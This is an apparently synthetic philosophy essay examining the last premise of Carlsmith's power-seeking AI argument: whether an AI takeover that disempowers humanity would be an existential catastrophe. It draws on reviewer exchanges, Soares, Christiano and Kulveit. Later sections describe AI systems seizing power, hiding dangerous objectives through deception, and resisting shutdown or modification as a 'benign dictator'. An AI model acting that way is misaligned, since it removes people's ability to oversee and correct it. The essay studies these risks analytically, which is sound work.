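# Would AI disempowerment of humanity be an existential catastrophe? The final premise of Carlsmith's argument

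## What the final premise says

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's entire long-term future. Extinction is the clearest example, but most researchers also include events that people would survive but that would permanently destroy almost all of humanity's potential. Many philosophers and computer scientists consider advanced artificial intelligence (AI) an existential risk. They worry that people will build AI systems more capable than humans, fail to give those systems the goals they intended, and lose control of the world to them.

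Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set this worry out as an argument with six premises. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation where he worked on existential risk. The argument covers the period up to 2070, and he gave each premise a rough probability:

1. Building APS systems, a class of powerful AI agents, will become possible and affordable (65%).
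2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough for someone to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
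6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what the system would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith calls such a system PS-misaligned (PS for "power-seeking") if problems with its objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. An AI system that seizes a power grid on a general's orders, or crashes the grid by mistake, is not PS-misaligned.

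Each probability is conditional on all the premises before it. The 95% is therefore the probability of an existential catastrophe given that people have built APS systems, that some of these have sought power because of faulty objectives and done enormous damage, and that they have gone on to take control from nearly everyone permanently. It does not cover a world in which people deliberately chose to share power with AI systems.

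The final premise barely changes Carlsmith's overall estimate. The first five probabilities multiply to about 5.4%, and the sixth lowers this to about 5.1%, which he reported as roughly 5%. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. If he had given the final premise a probability of 50%, his original estimate would have been 2.7%.

Carlsmith wrote of his 95% estimate, "I haven't thought about this one very much." The reason he gave was that such disempowerment seems very likely to be catastrophic for the potential value of civilization's future, which more or less restates the premise. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, gave a slightly fuller rationale in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He summarized Carlsmith's reasoning as being that, even if losing power need not be an existential catastrophe,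 it is hard to imagine an accidental loss turning out better than an intended one. Carlsmith replied in the same document that this was basically in line with what he meant. The comparison is weak support for 95%, because someone who expected a deliberate handover to go well could accept it and still expect an accidental one to go tolerably.

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, but he kept the wording of the final premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six premises directly from the chapter, and the last is "Such disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe", exactly as in the abstract of the 2021 report. Thorstad adds that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones. The 95% is best treated as a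 judgement from 2021. When Carlsmith announced the shorter version, the figure he quoted from its conclusion was a risk of more than 10% that he will live to see humans "permanently and involuntarily disempowered". That is a probability of disempowerment, with no separate number for the step from there to catastrophe.

### Existential catastrophe

Carlsmith takes the idea of an existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's looser definition is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilization could realistically develop, even if nobody dies. Such broad definitions are normal in the field. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) found only one author who reserved the term for extinction. Other definitions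 include the collapse of civilization, a permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, or suffering on an astronomical scale. If the term meant only extinction, the final premise would be false in every world where AI rulers kept people alive.

A long footnote in Carlsmith's report deals with ambiguities in Ord's definition, and they matter a good deal for AI takeover.

Ord says that the word "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Similarly, Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" for Earth-originating intelligent life in general, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. In the premise about disempowerment, though, Carlsmith means ordinary humans. Otherwise, AI systems that were moral agents could not disempower humanity by taking over, because they would be part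 of it. In the final premise, the broad sense is the natural one, because the future at stake may belong to AI successors (the systems that hold power after a takeover, and those they create), and the fact that they have replaced us does not by itself settle whether that future has lost its value.

The term "potential" also needs interpreting, because Ord deliberately does not specify how a set of possible futures determines it. One simple approach is to equate potential with the value of the best future still open. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and the one the AI rulers will build is worth 1. After the takeover, they could still build the flourishing future, since they have the resources and knowledge and lack only the inclination. On this approach, the best open future is still worth 100, so no catastrophe has occurred. Carlsmith compares this sense of "open" to his own freedom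 to jump out of a window, even though he won't do it.

The obvious repair is to weight each future by its probability, so that potential becomes expected value. This would make the takeover a catastrophe, but it would also make bad news one. If humans in control would have had an even chance of the future worth 100 and the future worth 1, the expected value before the takeover is 50.5. If the takeover cuts the chance of the better future to one in a thousand, expected value drops to about 1.1. But if astronomers discovered that the universe was a hundredth of the size they had thought, the expected value of the future might also fall by 99%, even though nothing had happened to anyone.

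The loss in expected value also depends on one's view of the baseline future, in which humans keep control. Someone who gives humans only a one-in-fifty chance of the flourishing future starts from an expected value of about 3, and the same takeover destroys a little over 60% of it. Neither Ord's definition nor Carlsmith's settles whether that loss is drastic.

The meaning of the 95% also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Suppose someone thinks that 95% of AI-run futures would be worthless and the other 5% would be as good as the baseline. On the expected-value reading, this person should be practically certain that a takeover is a catastrophe, because it destroys 95% of the future's value on average, and that average already includes the good futures. The 95% is the chance that things turn out badly only if catastrophe is defined by how the future actually goes. Carlsmith notes a related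 oddity, that on a subjective reading one assigns probabilities to one's own probabilities. He would prefer a fixed standard, such as what he would believe after six months' thought.

Like Ord, he leaves these problems unresolved. He says readers may substitute their own definition, as long as it picks out events that people concerned about the long-term future should be extremely concerned to prevent. The word "realistically" in his version seems to exclude the reading that measures potential by the best future still open, on which hardly any takeover by capable AI could count as an existential catastrophe. That leaves a reading close to expected value, which common sense restricts to events that change the world and not just our beliefs about it.

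### Disempowerment

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel said that disempowerment was the idea it would be most valuable to clarify further, since Carlsmith's report is mainly about predicting it. Some cases seemed obvious to him, such as AI systems killing everyone, or a purely AI-based government that takes no human input imprisoning or severely persecuting people. Carlsmith replied that these were close to the typical scenarios he imagined. He added one in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on the cosmic scales that he expects would otherwise have been possible. If we "mess up on AI", he wrote, humans will have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future compared with what they could have had.

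That addition widens the concept a lot. If people kept the Earth, healthy and at peace, while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and decided what happened there, those people would count as disempowered on Carlsmith's account. Their daily lives would be no worse, but they would have lost nearly all of the galaxy's resources, since it has more than a hundred billion stars and they would hold one planet.

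Garfinkel tested the boundary of disempowerment with the world of *The Age of Em* (2016), a book by the economist Robin Hanson. An em, or emulation, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person did. Software is easy to copy and speed up, so in Hanson's scenario ems soon do nearly all the work. Garfinkel could see a case both for and against saying that humanity in that world has suffered unintended and permanent disempowerment. To bring the example closer to AI, he allowed that the ems might come from very good imitation learning, in which engineers train a system to reproduce human behaviour, rather than from copying brains.

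If the ems hold practically all the power, then for Carlsmith, whether their world is a counterexample to the final premise depends first on whether they are human. He tends to think that literal emulations are human in the sense relevant to the empowerment of human values. If he is right, the em world is not a counterexample, because power has passed from some humans to others. The arrangement may be unjust, and life as one of many overworked copies may be grim, but these would be faults in a human future.

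The imitation learners are a harder case, because Carlsmith's answer was about literal emulated humans and does not obviously extend to them. A good emulation copies whatever in the brain produces a person's values, whereas imitation learning copies behaviour. Two systems can behave alike throughout training and still have different goals later, or differ in whether they feel anything.

If the ems are not human, he went on, it matters how intentional the transition was. Suppose every step was a trade both sides wanted. A firm takes on ems because they are cheaper than staff, a pensioner sells land to an em company at a good price, and a city hires em administrators who do the job better. After some decades the ems run everything, an outcome most humans would have rejected on reflection. Carlsmith called this "kind of an edge case" for his definitions, and one that could well be relevant in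 practice. People intended each trade but not the overall result, so the loss of power seems unintended in the way that matters for the final premise. But the case fits the earlier premises badly. They concern systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed, and a system that sells good work at a fair price may have no such flaw.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built an account of AI risk around cases of roughly this kind. They argue that humans could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated power-seeking. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought,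 the second reason disappears. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens productive and represented than one funded by taxes on those citizens. Firms that keep their human workers lose to firms that replace them, and the winners can spend their gains on shaping the laws and opinions that might have slowed the process.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher and a milder form of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which could end in extinction. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through owning capital or receiving a universal basic income, but their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never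 fell below its present level, because humanity could no longer choose how to use resources. They conclude that permanent disempowerment, even if gradual, would be an existential catastrophe.

This is close to Carlsmith's final premise without the power-seeking, and his 95% does not automatically apply to it. He assumed AI systems with objectives bad enough to turn them against people, which is some evidence about the kind of future they would build. In the gradual scenario, each system may be doing what its owner asked, so the argument depends heavily on what the AI-run economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues picture almost all activity going into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that humans cannot understand, in the service of goals irrelevant to humans. If that is right, the loss is clear. If the AI systems had lives worth living, humans would have lost just as much control,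 but the future might have lost much less value. Kulveit and colleagues judge societal systems by whether they satisfy what humans want, and leave aside whether they are ethical or just. Carlsmith's definition is about value, so a reader could accept everything in their paper about human influence and still doubt that relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe in his sense.

### The ethics behind the premise

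Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe by the value of the future, so whether an event qualifies doesn't depend only on how much it harms people now alive. Suppose AI systems killed all eight billion of us and then built a civilization as good as any that humans would have made. The killing would be the worst atrocity in history, but the final premise would be false in this case because the value of the long-term future would have fallen very little. The premise may well be true in the case of the people who keep their comfortable Earth, even though they suffer no harm they would notice from day to day.

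Some philosophers don't think that a lost future counts. Nearly all philosophers who write about human extinction agree that it would be bad in so far as it caused suffering or cut lives short. Equivalence views hold that it would be bad only for these reasons, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who holds this kind of view, sees nothing bad in humanity dying out if everyone freely decides not to have children. On these views, if AI killed everyone, it would still be the worst catastrophe possible because it would have the highest possible death toll, but the absence of future generations would not make it worse.

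Further-loss views also count the loss of the future people would have had. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody. Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though it need not hurt anyone. Some longtermists estimate that the reachable universe could hold at least 10^58 people, most of them digital, which would make eight billion deaths a tiny fraction of the loss. Other proponents care more about the end of art, science and friendship, or about the loss of what may be the only moral agents in the universe.

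Pro-extinctionists believe that a world without people would be better than one with them. David Benatar, the best known, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Like most pro-extinctionists, he condemns killing people to bring about extinction. The only means he accepts is for people to stop having children.

Disempowerment is broader than extinction, so verdicts about extinction do not always apply to it. On an equivalence view, a takeover that leaves people comfortable and deprives them only of the chance to settle space is hardly bad at all, so the final premise is false in that case. A lethal takeover is horrendous on the same view. Whether it also meets Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value lies in the remaining lives of people who already exist, which could be most of it for someone who gives no weight to adding new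 people. A pro-extinctionist would condemn the killing and might welcome humanity's absence afterwards, but only if the AI successors feel nothing. If they can suffer, the takeover only replaces human suffering with theirs. The premise is most secure on a further-loss view, but even there it depends on the successors not creating the missing value themselves.

Thorstad lists similar grounds for denying the final premise: good lives for people who would otherwise never exist might not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, or our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than us. Doubts about the worth of future lives apply to asteroids and pandemics as much as to AI, and anyone who holds them will probably have stopped accepting Carlsmith's argument well before the last step. The objection from wiser replacements, however, grants that the long-term future matters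 enormously. Carlsmith was writing for people who already believe that, so this is the objection he most needs to answer.

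## A world run by AI systems whose goals have no value

The best case for the final premise comes from Carlsmith's exchange with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of the report's reviewers. In his 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner argued that a world with many advanced AI systems would keep any bad one in check, much as competition between states restrains China and society restrains Amazon. Carlsmith replied with a toy example in which many very powerful AI systems dominate the world, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. None of them is conscious. They are close enough in power to hold one another in check, but humans and the institutions that serve them can no longer compete with any of them. Carlsmith expected that humans in this world would lose their power and that the resulting world, centred on clicks, would be bad by human standards.

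Such a world might contain nothing of value. Clicks are worth something today because they usually come from a person who is reading or buying. A system whose final goal is clicks does not need the person. It can build machines that click far more efficiently than humans, who have to eat and sleep. Once these systems control most energy and industry, each can best pursue its goal by turning whatever it holds into servers, clicking devices and defences against its rivals. Carlsmith calls the general difficulty a problem with proxies: a measure that goes along with something valuable in ordinary conditions can stop doing so when a system optimizes hard for the measure.

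The click-maximizers would still do much that looks like civilization, since they would need physics, engineering and probably contracts. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable even if nobody experiences having it could find some value there. But if value depends on somebody's life going well, the only value left is in the lives of any surviving humans. The philosopher David Chalmers told Smithsonian Magazine that a takeover by unconscious robots would be "about as disastrous and bleak a scenario as one could imagine". A world full of suffering would be worse, but a world with little or no value is bad enough for the final premise.

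Rivalry among the systems doesn't help, because it only determines which of their worthless goals are achieved. A galaxy divided among a hundred systems that make nothing worthwhile is no better than one held by a single such system. Carlsmith compared the position of humans in such a world to that of chimpanzees today. People compete with each other constantly, and no single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens.

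Aschenbrenner thought people could exploit the rivalry, since it should be easy to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith doubted this, because the system doing the fighting would itself seize power given the right opportunity, and anyone who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy. He took some comfort from slower scenarios, in which he expected complicated bargaining between humans and misaligned systems that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful. But this is a reason to lower the probability of the fifth premise, since the final premise applies only once humans have already lost.

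Carlsmith stipulated the clicks and the lack of consciousness, so the example doesn't show that real AI successors would be like this. The main reason to think they wouldn't be is convergence, the hypothesis that sufficiently intelligent systems end up with similar objectives, whatever they started with. If such systems converged on good objectives, the click-maximizers would eventually stop pursuing clicks.

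### Moral discovery

One hope is that intelligent minds discover what is right and are motivated by it. Aschenbrenner pointed out that evolution is a naive and dumb optimization process, yet it produced humans with a sophisticated morality. He saw no reason AI training should not do the same, and thought a smarter AI would be more likely than we are to know what is right.

This would rescue the future only if knowing what is right also changed the AI's goals. Carlsmith's report gives the example of a sophisticated program built to lose at chess, which would get better at losing as it became more intelligent. It might learn exactly what people mean by "good" and "right", but it would not conclude that it ought to win instead, or that it ought to reduce poverty.

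The example illustrates Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith, crediting Chalmers, acknowledges that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. We can infer little from the possibility of a brilliant click-maximizer about how often ordinary AI development would produce one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from the modest thesis to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, a move that makes hostile AI look likelier than the arguments justify. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that a correlation could arise because learning about morality may be entangled with learning other things a capable system needs to know.

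These are fair points about AI in general, but the final premise concerns only systems that have already seized power against people's wishes. If intelligence reliably brought good motives at that level of capability, it would be surprising that these systems had seized power. They might still develop good motives later, as they become smarter, but it is hard to see why that would happen only then.

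*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a narrower objection. It argues that David Hume's point, that no set of facts about the world tells you what to aim for, is persuasive for an AI's final goal but weak for the way the AI pursues that goal. How an AI pursues its goal could matter a great deal to people living through a takeover. It matters much less for the long-term future, because a system that aimed to fill the galaxy with clicks would still do so, even if it kept its promises and avoided needless harm along the way.

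Carlsmith thinks the right values for us are closely related to what we in particular happen to care about, so he doesn't expect other minds to find them by thinking harder. He asked Aschenbrenner whether a system trained to maximize clicks would end up with something like human morality. If not, he asked, was Aschenbrenner agnostic about which values were more worth pursuing, the system's or his own? Carlsmith thought such agnosticism would imply a kind of wholesale moral scepticism. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone cares about, can reject Carlsmith's view of morality but still needs some reason to think those facts would motivate a click-maximizer.

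### Cooperation

AI systems might treat others decently because doing so serves their own goals. The ordinary version of this idea relies on trade, reputation and the threat of retaliation, while a more exotic version relies on agents whose decisions are correlated.

Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the agents are copies of the same program, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so the realistic outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, which favours cooperating. If *p* is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither agent's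 choice causes the other's. Some writers extend the idea to agents that never meet.

Carlsmith replies that these incentives depend on an agent's situation, especially its power relative to the agents whose behaviour is correlated with its own. In the example, each agent loses 3 if it cooperates and the other does not, but disempowered humans have no comparable leverage over a click-maximizer. If nothing they do affects how many clicks it gets, it gains nothing from their cooperation, however closely their choices track its own. It might have excellent reasons to cooperate with other AI systems, since avoiding a war would leave more resources for clicks. Carlsmith suspects that convergence on cooperation "doesn't go as far as agents lacking in relative power would like", and notes that plenty of intelligent, strategic humans have committed atrocities.

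In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the AI risk researcher Nate Soares illustrates the point with a parable in which people from Earth meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether sentient life doesn't naturally respect other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The trade may benefit both sides, but the drones keep trading only because the humans are too powerful to kill.

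### Selection by competition

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel suggested a form of convergence that requires no moral insight. If some kinds of AI systems outcompete others, or the communities that use them outcompete other communities, he wrote, it may be close to inevitable that future systems will have certain highly competitive traits. This could happen whether or not people work out how to align AI. Carlsmith called Garfinkel's suggestion a helpful route to convergence to keep in mind.

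Unlike the other routes, this one can threaten the final premise even if the traits that win are worthless. If competition would have produced the same world under human control, the takeover has destroyed little value. But this requires that humans would have had almost no chance of escaping the competition. Suppose the winning traits lead to a future worth 1, and humans in control would have had a 20% chance of escaping the competition and reaching a future worth 100. The expected value under human control is then 20.8, and a takeover that guarantees the future worth 1 destroys about 95% of it. For the loss to be only half, the chance of escape would have to be about 1%. Garfinkel's claim holds only while competitive pressures persist, and people who kept control might agree to limit them.

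The traits might also be good. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge responds to the fear that intense competition among trillions of AI systems would eliminate every value except reproduction. He argues that intense competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Affection helps hold a group's members together, and anger motivates them to punish cheats. Competition also doesn't have to make everything the same. Many kinds of plankton exist, even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. AI societies under similar pressures might therefore develop values that we would recognize.

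Millidge thinks this happens only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain the strongest. They need to benefit from dealing with one another and remember who cheated. They also need limits on their computing power, because an agent that could always calculate the best moment to betray a partner would not need a general rule against betrayal. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems may not meet these conditions. They might differ enormously in power, merge with one another instead of trading, or calculate every time whether to betray a partner.

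Even if AI systems met all the conditions among themselves, humans would not meet the first, because disempowered people are by definition not roughly equal in power to their rulers. One commenter on the talk objected that there is no good reason to expect the resulting trust and affection to include humans, or even machines capable of experience. The commenter wrote that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but a world with only corporations in it would be dead. Carlsmith's click-maximizers could also be excellent at this kind of cooperation.

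*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that selection favours agents whose goals centre on intelligence itself, such as keeping their options open and improving their models of the world, and that the ultimate attractor, if there is one, is "neither human morality nor paperclips". Such a world would probably contain much more science than the click world. But a goal can help a system survive without making its survival good for anyone, and an unconscious system that accumulates intelligence forever is not obviously a better successor than one that accumulates clicks.

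### The cosmopolitan argument

Carlsmith says the click world is bad by human lights. Soares wrote his post largely to answer the objection that these are the wrong standards to use, and that we should not expect AI successors to share our tastes. He would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own kinds of fun, even if he struggled to understand them. But he expects a future without any fun.

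Soares starts by observing that a broad concern for all minds is itself a particular value. People have selfish desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, and inclusive ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and wanting aliens to fulfil their alien desires. The inclusive desires are about others, but they are still ours, and other minds need not find them compelling. Soares thinks we would value only a very small share of the futures a mind could want, even though that share includes futures with strange minds in them.

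Complicated goals would not necessarily make such a world valuable. In a second parable, an AI trained to predict text destroys all life within its reach and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped and perform dances that satisfy abstract drives the AI picked up in training, and no two of their utterances are alike. But the puppets feel nothing, there is no audience, and the AI has had itself dismantled.

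Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that someone who is tolerant of other kinds of minds can still have reason to reject most of them. Most possible minds, they argue, don't want a diverse universe, and a powerful one that came first would use its lead to take the resources that other civilizations needed. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance. They also say that a superintelligence might lack consciousness, and they think even a conscious one would be unlikely to want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds.

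Carlsmith made a similar argument to Aschenbrenner, saying that the set of values we would be happy to see a system optimize to the extreme is quite small and closely tied to the accidents of being human. But if good outcomes require such precise values, many humans may not have them either, and a future under their control might be worth less than we assume. Carlsmith wrote in a later essay that the fragility of value should make people more uncomfortable about trying to control the values that steer the future.

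The biggest gap in the cosmopolitan argument is between possible minds and likely ones. Most possible goals may well be worthless, but we can infer from this what AI systems will want only if training selects goals with little regard to whether they are good. The argument also depends on the system putting nearly all its resources into its goals, leaving no room for weaker and kinder desires. Soares says that his post states his position without arguing for it at length. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, and Millidge thinks language models therefore start with a strong prior towards widely shared human values. As the chess example illustrates, a system can understand these values without having them. Still, its objectives could be faulty enough to make it seize power without being as remote from ours as clicks.

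Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one of them about kindness. Humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and Christiano thinks we devote well over a millionth of our resources to it. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. He therefore finds it very hard to be confident that AI systems would not spare even a trillionth of their resources for us, particularly as developers train them to imitate people and to behave kindly. Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, and that most of them could go badly for it. Christiano answered that someone who wanted to help would ask the creatures what they thought, and would notice that they did not want to be murdered. Another commenter doubted that such kindness would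 survive extreme optimization.

I find Christiano's side of this exchange more persuasive on whether humans would survive.

 

Even so, kindness on that scale hardly affects the final premise. A trillionth of the reachable universe might keep everyone alive and rich, but if the AI systems filled the rest with clicks, nearly all of the future's value would still be lost.

Christiano's other objection matters more here. He summarized what he took to be the view of Robin Hanson and of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. On this view, humans and AI systems will probably want different things, but our ancestors' values also gave way to ours, and we should not create a permanent slave society to prevent this from happening again. The same view holds that sterile outcomes such as endless paperclips make a handover look terrible only by relying on "wildly unrealistic premises" about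 what AI systems would bring about. Christiano himself is much more worried about a takeover. He gave it about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and thought it would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

The objection applies to Carlsmith's example as well as to Soares's parable. Soares made the puppet shows complex, so he anticipated the complaint that real AI goals would not be as simple as paperclips. But the shows are worthless mainly because he stipulated that nobody in them or watching them feels anything, just as Carlsmith stipulated that the click-maximizers are unconscious. Anyone who uses these examples to support a probability of 95% also has to argue that AI systems capable of taking over the world would probably build something equally worthless.

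## Worlds in which the AI rulers are conscious, benign or better than us

The click-maximizers' world was worthless because nobody in it felt anything. If each system instead felt satisfaction whenever a click arrived, the galaxy of servers would hold an enormous number of satisfied minds, and it would be much less obvious that the future had lost its value.

### Conscious successors

A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. Welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences on hedonistic versions of the view, and of getting what one wants on preference versions. Neither version gives extra weight to humans. If AI successors are moral patients (beings whose interests count morally for their own sake) and they mostly get what they want, a total utilitarian has no immediate reason to think their future is worth less than ours. An AI takeover would differ from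 an asteroid that killed everyone, because a different civilization would remain on Earth.

Clicks are a silly thing to want, but a luxury watch is fairly silly too, and the pleasure its owner gets from it still counts. What matters on this view is whether the successors feel anything, and there are reasons to think consciousness is not rare. Octopuses are probably conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so evolution seems to have produced consciousness at least twice. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could in principle copy.

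But evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't face. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and it learns from pain while it acts. Engineers usually train a neural network with a separate procedure that measures its errors and adjusts it, and the network never receives the error as an input. Pleasure and pain may have evolved to let animals learn while acting, which AI systems trained this way don't need to do.

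Even if the successors are conscious, a defender of the final premise can argue that humans would have created far more welfare. That is not obvious, because few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, would rather preserve wild land than cover it with computers running happy minds, and breed other conscious creatures mainly for food. If humans kept control and spent the galaxy's wealth on ordinary consumption, AI systems would do the work, and whether those systems were conscious would depend mostly on which kind was cheaper to run. The same would be true in an economy that AI systems ran for themselves.

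The best answer is that deliberate efforts to create welfare matter more than welfare produced as a side effect. A computer designed to support wonderful lives could probably produce far more welfare than one that runs a factory and happens to be conscious. Suppose it produces a thousand times as much for the same energy, and humans devote 1% of their resources to such computers. That 1% would then produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. On these invented figures, which civilization produces more welfare depends almost entirely on which contains more altruists, rather than on how pleasant ordinary economic life is.

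AI rulers could also design wonderful experiences for themselves, and a selfish pleasure counts as much as any other. But selfish rulers, whether AI or human, have no reason to create billions of other happy beings. Selfishness therefore lowers the value of both futures, and which one is better depends on the altruists in each.

We know that some humans want to fill the universe with good lives, but we don't know whether AI successors would. Suppose 10,000 value systems could be built from human moral concepts, humanity holds 100 of them, and each of those 100 gets an equal share of the future. If yours is among them, it gets 1%. If AI successors draw their own 100 at random, yours has a 1% chance of being included and would then get 1%, so its expected share is 0.01%. Human control would then be a hundred times better by your standards, even though you disagree with most humans.

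The draw would not really be random, however. The human writing that AI systems learn from is full of concern for happiness and suffering, and conscious beings of many kinds might come to value happiness for themselves. But humans who care about strangers' happiness probably do so partly because they share other people's feelings, and while an AI system has good reason to learn to predict suffering, it has much less reason to care about it.

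That indifference could make conscious successors worse than unconscious ones. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well. A ruler that needed trillions of workers and didn't care how they felt might build them to feel pain if this made them more effective. Such a world could have a value far below zero, which was roughly the value of the click world.

So a total utilitarian has some reason to expect less value from AI successors than from humans, mainly because some humans would deliberately try to create good lives. This is a reason to prefer human control, but it is far too weak to justify 95% confidence that the alternative is a catastrophe.

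### A benign dictator

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel imagined a system that acts as though it cares about human welfare and inequality, but resists shutdown and modification more than we would like. He compared it to a benign dictator who is pretty good by our present values, except that he is committed to remaining dictator. Garfinkel thought that if people's values will get worse over time, perhaps through random drift, the present generation might do better by accidentally creating such a system than by keeping control.

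Garfinkel was unsure whether this would count as disempowerment if the median person still had about as much individual freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say it would not be the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans were still free to direct "tons of resources" as they wanted.

People who kept a comfortable Earth while AI systems settled the galaxy would meet Garfinkel's standard but not Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's standard is better for an argument about the long-term future, because most of what the future could contain lies beyond Earth.

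But his reply removes the counterexample by narrowing what counts as disempowerment, and some benign dictators still fit the narrower definition. An AI ruler could make every decision about the galaxy and use its resources much as thoughtful humans would have. Humans would direct nothing, so they would be disempowered by any definition, but the future might be nearly as good as the one they lost.

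How likely this is depends on how good the ruler's values are, because nobody can correct them later. A benign dictator that enforced the average moral opinions of 1700 would have kept slavery. If our own opinions contain mistakes that serious, a ruler that shares them would preserve those mistakes. Garfinkel's worry about drift is reasonable, but we are glad of many past changes in moral opinion, and a permanent ruler with our present values would prevent further improvement as well as decline.

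### Mild misalignment

Aschenbrenner thought that a takeover would most likely result in something like a benign dictator, and he compared the typical outcome to the wrong political party winning an election. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he argued that people would fight hard against AI systems with terrible objectives, as they fought the Nazis, and would probably win. The systems that succeed would therefore mostly be ones that nobody tried very hard to stop. He gave the example of an AI that maximizes GDP and understands what GDP is supposed to measure, so it doesn't simply fake the statistics. Such an AI might neglect opera, but he thought human society already does something similar, and that the AI might do better by settling space while humans stayed at home.

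This is a sound point about conditional probability, but how much it matters depends on how well people can resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of AI systems attempting a takeover have terrible objectives and 10% have mildly flawed ones. If people stop 80% of the terrible systems and only 20% of the mild ones, the mild ones account for 31% of successful takeovers. If people can barely resist, stopping 10% of the terrible systems and 5% of the mild ones, the mild ones still account for only about 10%.

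Carlsmith expected the world to be closer to the hopeless case. He replied that in most scenarios where his first five premises hold, humans want to stop the process, or would have wanted to, and can't. By that stage AI systems have caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, which is hard to reconcile with everyone being unconcerned about the outcome.

Deception weakens Aschenbrenner's argument further. People fight the systems that look dangerous, so their resistance favours systems that look mild, including terrible ones that hide their nature well. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that AI systems could keep up this deception for years while people gave them increasing control. Carlsmith thought that deception follows fairly directly from seeking power over a long period, and that AI systems would take much of their power without people handing it to them.

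He also doubted that a world optimized for GDP would be nearly as good as it sounds. GDP is another proxy for human welfare, and an AI that pushed production to its limits could break the connection between the two, even if it understood the concept perfectly. Carlsmith said he was worried that AI values would have nothing to do with what we care about, not that they would be evil in the way the Nazi comparison suggests.

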